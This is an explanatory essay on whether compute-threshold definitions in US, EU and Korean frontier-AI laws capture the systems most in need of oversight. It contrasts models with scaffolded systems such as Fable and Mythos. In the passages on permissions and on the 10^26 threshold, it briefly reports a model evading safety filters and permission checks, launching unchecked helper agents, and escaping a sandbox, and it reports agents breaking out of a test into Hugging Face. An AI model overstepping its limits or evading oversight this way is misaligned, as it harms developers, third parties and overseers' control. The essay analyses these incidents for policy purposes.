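# Do model-level definitions of frontier AI capture the systems most in need of oversight?

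## What is the difference between an AI model and an AI system?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its time. Governments began to write rules for it in 2023, out of concern that it could help people make weapons or break into computers, or that it could escape human control. Such rules need a definition that identifies the few AI products they cover. Most definitions so far describe an AI model, usually by the amount of computation used to train it. But people usually use a model as part of a system, in which other software gives the model tools and instructions and limits what it can do. Whether a definition of the model identifies the AI most in need of oversight depends on how much of the risk comes from the model and how much from the rest of the system.

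### From weights to action

An *AI model* is a trained network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them. In a language model, the program takes in some text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers set the weights through training, in which they repeatedly adjust them to improve the output. *Training compute* is the total number of operations this takes. Lawmakers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and have mostly set thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

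Suppose a company wants an AI to find a security flaw in its software and repair it. The model can only write text, so it cannot open a file by itself. This is true even of very advanced models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's report on testing those models, notes that Claude "outputs text only". To act, the model needs a *scaffold*, which is ordinary software around the model. The scaffold adds a list of available tools to the model's input, such as a command that reads a file and another that runs the program. When the model writes a request in the right format, the scaffold executes it and adds the result to the input so the model can continue. In this way the model can read the code, write a test, receive a report that the program crashed, edit a line and test again. An *agent* is a system in which a model takes a series of actions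 like this towards a goal, with little human input. Some scaffolds also keep notes between sessions, or run several models at once and divide the work among them.

Permissions determine what the actions can reach. A bad command ruins only a copy of the company's code if the system runs on an isolated machine, but the same command from the same model can take the service down if the company has supplied the password to its live server. A system's access can also turn out wider than its settings allow. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched helper agents with the checks switched off. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment,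 and read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity.

*Inference compute*, also called test-time compute, is the number of operations a trained model uses while working on a task, and it grows with each fragment of text the model generates. Developers use training compute once per model, but every task requires inference compute, and a user can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, allowing more rounds of the loop or running more copies. Anthropic's security tests set explicit limits of this kind, and one test allowed 300 turns per attempt. In a variant of that test, the scaffold inserted a message telling the model to keep trying whenever it gave up early without full success. The average score rose from 11.80 to 12.61 points out of 16 with the same weights.

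An *AI system* is one or more models together with the tools, instructions, software, permissions and safeguards through which people use them. Safeguards blur the line between model and system a little. Developers build some of the protection into a model's weights by training it to refuse some requests, and they add filters that work outside the model.

### One model, two systems

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations with beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. After going through the accompanying system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the more permissive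 safeguards of Mythos are the only difference between the two.

Anthropic's system card for version 5.1, published two months earlier, describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations with identical weights. In Fable, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it runs. The probe passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which classifies the conversation. The results from the probe and this classifier together determine whether Fable blocks the request. On most of Fable's interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. The product called Fable 5.1 therefore contains several trained models.

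The difference in risk between the two configurations appears large. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, on flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser that version 148 had already fixed. The model received a collection of crashes in 50 categories and had to turn one into a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to run an attacker's commands. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, while Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model, succeeded in 131. The test environment lacked the browser's own sandbox and some other defences, so the result does not measure how often Mythos could take over a real user's computer. There is no matching figure for Fable 5.1. Its filters fired so consistently across the cyber tests that Anthropic judged its performance on them to be nearly the same as that of Opus 4.8, and concluded that Fable offers attackers nothing that the older model did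 not.

That conclusion depends on the filters working. A user who got past them would have Mythos's full capabilities, because the weights are the same. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a technique for defeating the safeguards, and judged jailbreaking extremely difficult but not impossible. Someone who stole the weights would not need a jailbreak, because the external filters would remain on Anthropic's computers. Regulators therefore have good reason to care about the model itself, however strong its developer's safeguards are.

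Anthropic sells a third system on the same weights, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for people to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, and every business on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it without the vetting that direct access to Mythos requires.

A system also changes after release. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June 2026, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Fable's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. In *Behold Mythos!*, the education company DeepLearning.AI described these limits on users as unprecedented.

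Two months later Anthropic loosened the biology filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology news site *The Next Web*, reported a cut of about 85% in blocked requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a different model. A filter change like this alters what the public can get from a system without changing its training compute.

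### Why laws single out a frontier

Most AI is not frontier AI, and many of AI's harms are unrelated to the frontier. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist made this point in 2023, after two Washington research centres, CSET and CNAS, held workshops on regulating frontier AI. They wrote that discrimination by algorithms does not arise mainly from the most advanced systems. The case for separate rules for frontier AI rests on its severe risks and unpredictability. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, observes that developers cannot readily predict what the most advanced models will be able to do, and may not know even after building them.

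In this debate, "frontier" can mean the models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a group that no longer includes older models as the field advances. It can also mean every model above some level of risk, a group that only grows. Toner and Fist found the first group more feasible to regulate, because uncertainty is greatest at the cutting edge and governments can start by asking for information.

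Regulators cannot measure a model's risk directly, so they use training compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Compute is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can verify it, and a high threshold spares small companies, which cannot afford such training runs. But compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability as better algorithms produce capable models from less of it. Capability is also an imperfect proxy for risk, since Fable and Mythos have the same underlying capability but different levels of risk. *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions built from nested proxies easily drift from their purpose, especially once companies have a reason to influence the measurement. Toner and Fist cite a precedent from finance, where many people split large transactions into smaller ones when American law required reports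 of those above $10,000.

A definition is *under-inclusive* if it misses something that has the risk the law is aimed at, such as a cheaply trained model with dangerous skills, and *over-inclusive* if it covers something without that risk, such as an expensive model with no dangerous skills. Drafters often accept more of one problem to reduce the other. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that exceeded a compute threshold *or* performed similarly to models that did, which guarded against under-inclusion. The final version covered models that exceeded the threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which guarded against over-inclusion.

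### What makes a system need oversight

How much oversight a system needs depends on the capability of its underlying models, its access to tools and targets, its safeguards, and its reach, meaning how many people use it and how much depends on it. European law already places extra duties on online platforms with very many users, and participants in the 2023 workshops suggested something similar for AI. The three Anthropic products on the 5.1 weights have the same underlying capability but differ in access, safeguards, and reach.

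| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | Claude Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the main model | Same weights | Same weights | Same weights |
| Access to tools and targets | Depends on what the user connects | Depends on what the user connects | The customer's code |
| Safeguards | Strict filters in biology and cybersecurity | Looser filters for vetted users | A narrow task, with human review of repairs |
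| Reach | General public | Vetted people and organisations | All Claude Enterprise customers |

No formula combines the four. A small gap in Fable's filters matters more because Fable has many users, while a single malicious Mythos customer could do serious damage without any such gap. Training compute is relevant only to the top row of the table.

### Triggers and duties

A law's *trigger* is the test that determines whether it covers a model, a system or a developer. A *duty* is what the covered party must then do, such as test, report or publish. The trigger and the duty can concern different objects. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined the models it covered regardless of their safeguards. Under such a trigger, Fable and Mythos count as one model.

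Rules that apply to a company because of its model can still lead it to assess the system as well. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company meets its obligations under two such sets of rules, California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, Anthropic sorts models into tiers of cyber risk, which inform the protections it must develop before a broad release. For version 5.1, it measured the model's skill with the safeguards off, then assessed the system by separately measuring how well Fable's filters caught harmful requests.

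If a definition is too broad, lawmakers can reduce the burden by imposing few duties on covered parties that pose little risk, or by letting them earn an exemption. They can't fix a definition that is too narrow this way, because the duties don't apply to parties it leaves out. If a company builds a dangerous agent on a model just below the threshold, and no other trigger applies, the law doesn't require the company to test the agent, report on it or tell anyone that it exists.

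## What do current laws count as a frontier model?

Whether a model falls below a threshold depends on the law and what it counts. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, lists California, New York and Illinois as the American states with frontier AI laws. All three set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The European Union sets it at 10^25 FLOP, but developers can contest their model's classification, and the European Commission can include models below the threshold. The American figure comes from a presidential order that is no longer in force. Lawmakers have since added several other tests to it and dropped most of them.

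### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined "dual-use foundation models" in two ways. The broader, capability-based definition, which *Legal Considerations* quotes in full, covered models that had learned from broad data, contained at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), worked across a wide range of contexts and performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform well at such tasks.

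That description is hard to apply before training, and experts could disagree about a finished model. For its reporting duties, the order told the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions and to update them regularly. Until the department did so, a simpler definition applied. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. (Integer operations are the whole-number counterpart of FLOP. Counting both stops a developer from escaping the threshold by changing the number format.)

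The two definitions could classify the same model differently. Suppose a company had trained a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations and found that it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The model would have met the capability definition, but the reporting duties followed the compute definition, so the company would not have had to report it. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the order introduced the figure, and sees no strong technical basis for it. The figure nevertheless survived in American law, but none of the later definitions described below has an equivalent of the order's lower figure for biological models.

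### From "or" to "and" in California

California's SB 1047 started from the same number. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 had two alternative tests:

- the developer trained the model with more than 10^26 operations; *or*
- the developer used enough computing power that one could reasonably expect the model to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26, as judged by common benchmarks.

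Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance test and added a test of cost, so that a model had to meet two conditions together:

- the developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations; *and*
- that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

Adding a test with "or" can only widen the covered group, while adding one with "and" can only narrow it, so the change from the May version to the final one replaced a guard against under-inclusion with a guard against over-inclusion. If better algorithms let a company match the best models of 2024 with only 2 × 10^25 operations, the May version would cover the new model because of its performance, but the final version would leave it out, however dangerous it was. If computing became cheap and a start-up trained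 a mediocre model on 2 × 10^26 operations for $60 million, the May version would cover that model and the final version would not.

The cost test would have made no difference at first. A threshold of $100 million for 10^26 operations equals one dollar per 10^18 operations, and computing in 2024 cost more than that, so every model above the compute threshold was also above the cost threshold. But the price of computing has historically fallen fast, and once it dropped below one dollar per 10^18 operations, the cost test would have become the stricter of the two. At 25 cents, $100 million buys 4 × 10^26 operations, so the effective compute threshold would have quadrupled without a vote. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but the $100 million was fixed in the statute, so lowering the compute figure would not have brought models that cost less than that back under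 the law.

Under the May version, developers would have had to predict how well a model would score before training it. The version also fixed the performance bar at the 2024 level, so it would have covered more models each year as ordinary models caught up.

The final bill also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so none of these tests took effect.

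### SB 53 and the return to a single number

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out California's definition in layers. A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, built for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law has no cost or performance test, so a model's capability does not affect whether it counts as a frontier model.

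A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, using or intending to use the threshold amount of computing power. The law therefore covers developers from the start of training, before anyone knows what the model can do. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Late amendments raised that figure from $100 million. They also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill and deleted the state Attorney General's power to adjust which developers it covered.

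Computation after the first training run can push a model over the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the total includes later fine-tuning and modifications. New York and Illinois spell out the rule in nearly identical words, listing the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". (In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts many tasks and developers adjust its weights to favour the attempts that score well.) If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. Without this rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by splitting one long training run into two stages.

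The rule is harder to apply when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. Suppose a start-up downloads a frontier model whose weights are public and fine-tunes it with a tiny amount of computation. Including the original run, the fine-tuned model took more than 10^26 operations to train, so it is arguably a frontier model. But California law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model, and the start-up has done neither. On the most natural reading, the start-up isn't a frontier developer, even though its model may be a frontier model.

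### New York's two versions

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025. The original text, archived as AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, the same two conditions as the final SB 1047. It also covered a model made from such a model by knowledge distillation, if the new model's computing cost exceeded $5 million.

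*Distillation* means training a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. It can transfer much of the larger model's ability at a small fraction of the cost, so the smaller model can easily fall below a compute threshold. New York's distillation test had no minimum number of operations. A distilled model that cost $6 million to train counted as a frontier model if its capabilities were "similar or equivalent" to those of the original.

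The test would have reached fewer companies than it seems to. The act placed its duties on *large developers*, which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A leading laboratory that distilled its own flagship model would easily have met this condition. A small company that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the act. A model distilled from another distilled model did not count as a frontier model, because the model it was distilled from had to meet the 10^26 and $100 million tests itself.

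In January 2026 a state senator introduced a bill to repeal and replace the new article. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's definitions, and Maldonado dates the resulting amendments to March 2026. They removed the $100 million floor, so the law now covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever it cost. They also stopped covering distilled models unless their own training passes that threshold. The test for the heavier duties is now $500 million in annual revenue, as in California, instead of spending on computing. The amended article takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

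### Illinois and the federal proposals

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same threshold, counts the same kinds of later training toward it, and applies the same revenue test. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The Illinois legislature considered the case of a start-up that modifies another company's model. Under a Senate amendment to the bill, the company that trained a frontier model would not become responsible for versions made by unaffiliated people, and a person who made such a version would be a frontier developer only if they met the definition with respect to that version. The final definition leaves this out. It covers a person who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the technical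 specification, but it states less clearly than California's that the person must have used all of that power themselves.

A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly took its two thresholds from the final SB 1047, but a model would have to meet only one of them, either 10^26 operations or $100 million in computing costs. The bill would therefore cover a model that reached the cost threshold with fewer than 10^26 operations, which SB 315 does not cover.

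In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft defines a frontier model as the states do, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. But it counts a developer as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeds $50 million, while the states apply a revenue test only to large frontier developers. A start-up with no sales that trained a model with 10^27 operations would have to publish a basic report in California, but the federal draft would not cover it. The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, which would probably suspend much of the three state laws.

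Obernolte and five co-sponsors then turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold and the cumulative count. It sets no revenue floor for ordinary frontier developers, but sorts bigger ones by both revenue and spending over the previous three years. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill is still far from becoming law. In mid-September 2026, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

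### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act began in 2021 as a law about the intended purpose of AI systems, such as sorting job applications. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 forced lawmakers to cover models with no single purpose, as Lenhart, Adams and colleagues recount in their short histories of AI definitions. They added separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, with additional duties for those that pose *systemic risk*. A model is classified as posing systemic risk in two steps.

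To count as a frontier model under the EU's AI Act, a model must first be general-purpose, meaning that it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines say a model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The guidelines exclude models that only transcribe speech, sharpen images or compose music, even above this threshold, and include unusually versatile models below it. The Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, whereas the American definitions apply from the start of training.

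The model must also have *high-impact capabilities*. Article 3(64) of the Act defines these by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission.

The presumption is *rebuttable*, but above 10^25 FLOP the developer has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. In Europe, the developer of a model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP that scores far below the current leaders can present those results and argue for exemption. An American developer whose mediocre model has passed 10^26 has no such option under the state laws. *Legal Considerations* describes the European threshold as sufficient but not necessary for coverage, though it is sufficient only if the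 developer doesn't successfully rebut the presumption.

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still qualify in two ways. It meets the definition if it has high-impact capabilities, which can be established with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model that it judges to have equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The criterion on benchmarks and evaluations also mentions the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to.

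Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with duties of their own, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained on 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Almost all fine-tuning by customers falls far below that. Because the threshold rises with the computation used to train the original, companies that adapt the biggest models are the least likely to be covered for their changes.

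South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties to AI "systems" whose cumulative training compute passes a threshold set by government decree. Because the threshold measures only training compute, adding tools to a model or running it for longer doesn't bring a system closer to it. The wording leaves open whether the training compute of several models in one system should be added together.

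### What a scaffold can change

| Law | Status | Trigger | Later training that counts | Effect of inference compute, scaffolds and groups of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, reporting duties | Revoked | Over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 mainly on biological sequences | Not specified | None |
| California SB 1047, May 2024 | Amended | Over 10^26, *or* similar expected performance | Not specified | None directly; a benchmark run with tools might have mattered |
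| California SB 1047, final | Vetoed | Over 10^26 *and* over $100 million | Fine-tuning of a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 and over $10 million | None |
| California SB 53 | In force | Foundation model over 10^26 | Fine-tuning and other modifications | None |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Replaced | Over 10^26 *and* over $100 million, *or* distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Distillation, as a separate test | None |
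| New York RAISE Act, amended | From January 2027 | Foundation model over 10^26 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Foundation model over 10^26 | Same as New York | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Over 10^26; developer's revenue over $50 million | Not compared here | None |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Foundation model over 10^26 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other substantial modifications | None |
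| EU AI Act | In force | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25, or designation | Cumulative; new provider if a modification exceeds a third of the original | Possible through designation |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force | AI system above a training-compute figure set by decree | Cumulative | None for inference compute and scaffolds; unclear for groups |

All the American laws and bills in the table count operations used in training. This includes the computation a model uses to generate trial answers during reinforcement learning, but not the computation the finished model uses to generate the same number of answers for a customer. A scaffold requires no training, so it adds nothing to the total. The laws and bills also count each model separately, so an agent that divides its work between two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each contains no frontier model, although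 their combined training exceeds the threshold.

California and New York define an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based *system* that infers from its input how to generate outputs, so a lawyer could argue that a complete agent counts as a model. This would make little difference for an agent built on a single model, because the scaffold adds no training compute. It could matter for a group of models if a court agreed to treat the group as one model.

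Drafters did consider systems in other parts of these laws. New York's original act required developers to describe how they would test whether running a model with more computing power, or combining it with other software, would increase the risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments dropped that requirement. Under the U.S. House bill, a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature, is a "substantial modification" if it requires a new risk assessment. Both provisions concern models that have already passed the compute threshold.

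Only the EU AI Act lets a regulator cover a model partly because of the system around it. If a model trained on 8 × 10^24 FLOP became the core of a widely used and highly autonomous agent, the Commission could consider its tools, autonomy and number of users under Annex XIII. The Commission would still be designating the model rather than the agent, and would have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

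## Does training compute still identify the most capable models?

A training-compute threshold works well only if the most capable models also took the most computation to train. Governments had good reason to expect this when they settled on 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in 2023. By the end of 2026, some models at the frontier fell below the American threshold, and forecasters expected the number of models above it to keep growing.

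### Why regulators count compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) bases its detailed case for the measure on *scaling laws*, the measured relationships between training compute and a model's error in predicting text. More compute lowers the error, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm, partly because people can misuse it for more purposes and partly because more people come to depend on it.

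Compute is also easy to count. An Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI in the early 2020s, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations. Training runs achieve only part of a chip's top speed, but a developer that has reserved the chips knows roughly how much compute the run will use before it starts. The developer can therefore tell a regulator about a model before it exists, when nobody can yet test its capabilities or count its users.

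Training compute is a fairly hard measure to cheat. A developer can stay below a threshold by using less compute, but with the same methods it will get a weaker model, so there is less reason for the law to cover it. Companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

Heim and Koessler proposed compute as an *initial filter* to identify models that regulators should look at and whose risks developers must study. Closer tests of a model's capabilities, rather than compute, would then determine which safety measures it needs, and a developer could drop any precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. However, a dangerous model that the filter misses would never reach those tests. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, had argued that compute was a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim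 and Koessler accepted some of her points but thought she had paid too little attention to a threshold's limited role.

### What the era of large pretraining runs offered

*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text. For several years, companies made better models mainly by making this stage bigger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how this helped regulators. Big runs needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which governments could track. Scaling laws let regulators predict roughly how good the next model would be. Only a few rich companies could afford such runs, so regulators could leave everyone else alone.

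Caputo saw signs that this period was ending. News reports said leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and some prominent researchers blamed a shortage of good training text. One estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion fragments of text, while leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion, so the shortage had apparently arrived earlier than the estimate implied. Meanwhile, companies were getting better results from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Caputo expected that if capability came from many sources, more companies would reach the frontier by different routes and governments would find them harder to track.

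The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. Compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward a model's legal total of training compute, but the extra compute a reasoning model uses to answer a question does not.

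The method behind the index makes it possible to compare models of different sizes and ages. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and assumed that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100% and α describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. The researchers then found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Because the tests overlap, two models can be compared even if they never took the same one.

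Some of the results don't match a ranking by training compute. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet, and it received a capability score of 2.09. The much smaller o1-mini, an earlier reasoning model, received 2.16 at its highest setting. GPT-4.5 may well be better at things these tests measure poorly, but on this scale, a law targeting the model with the most pretraining compute would have targeted the weaker of the two.

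### Anthropic's disclosure

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so for years this debate relied on outside estimates. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

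Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, discussed the policy consequences the same day. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, he said that some of the models were well below 10^26 FLOPs and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms. A law that used only the 10^26 threshold could therefore miss capable models. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish also confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. That makes it comparable with the cumulative total in the state laws.

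SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but this duty does not apply to a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has published long system cards anyway, but SB 53 would allow a less forthcoming company with equally efficient methods to release its model without a report.

The disclosure was surprising because the compute used in large training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 operations. Three more years of fourfold growth would multiply that by 64 and bring the largest runs to about 1.3 × 10^27. At that pace, the most capable models would have stayed far above a fixed threshold, and better algorithms would have let only trailing companies train their models below it.

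How could outsiders be so wrong? A common approximation of training compute is

6 × weights used per fragment of text × fragments of training data.

Companies rarely publish either quantity. In a reply to the forum post, Vladimir Nesov said he had estimated the compute for the Claude Opus 4 models partly from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins. He had assumed about 650 billion weights in use and 120 fragments of text for each weight, which gives 3 × 10^26 under the formula. After the disclosure, he revised his guesses to 450 billion weights and 60 fragments, which gives about 7 × 10^25. Neither change is enormous, but together they move the estimate from three times the American threshold to below it.

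Heim and Koessler call compute externally verifiable, which is true for a cloud company with access to its customer's records. A regulator without such access would have to rely on the developer's figure or on guesses.

Kaplan and McCandlish did not say which models were above the threshold. Nesov points out that "most" would still be accurate if Mythos and Fable, the most capable Claude models, had used more than 10^26. He thinks the models below it probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5, which wrote working exploits in about half of the Firefox trials described earlier. If he is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's most capable model of 2026 but misses others with considerable skill in breaking into software.

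Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's total spending on it has grown much faster than a list of its training runs would suggest. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, the price implied by the cost test in SB 1047, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, or about what Anthropic spends in a day. Most of Anthropic's spending pays for other things, such as experiments and answering customers' requests. The threshold counts only the operations that went into one model, so it leaves out the experiments that made its training so efficient.

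These figures also qualify Caputo's prediction about the industry. Leading companies no longer need a record-breaking training run for every frontier model, but developing a frontier model still seems to require a research budget that very few companies can match.

McCandlish's example of the threshold failing was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which may be separate from the compute threshold. SB 53 has its own definition of the incidents a developer must report, and a loss of control over a frontier model counts only if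 it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the hack even if the compute threshold had been lower.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *g* each year, then a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take

10^26 / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. The result depends heavily on *g*. With models of different years on one scale, researchers can compare how much compute it took to reach the same capability, and Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. An older study by OpenAI researchers, on image recognition from 2012 to 2019, found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, which is a factor of about 1.7 a year.

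| Years elapsed | FLOP needed at a sixfold yearly gain | FLOP needed with a doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

About three years separate Biden's executive order from the end of 2026. At the slower rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the order appeared would still require well over the European threshold of 10^25 at the end of that period, though far less than the American threshold. At the faster rate, it would require less than a twentieth of the European threshold. The compute required would fall below 10^25 after about 15 months at the faster rate and after nearly four and a half years at the slower one.

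After three years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, a model that just reaches 10^26 operations is as capable as one that would have taken 2.2 × 10^28 operations with the original methods. An unchanged statutory threshold therefore covers new models only when they are far more capable than the models that first met it.

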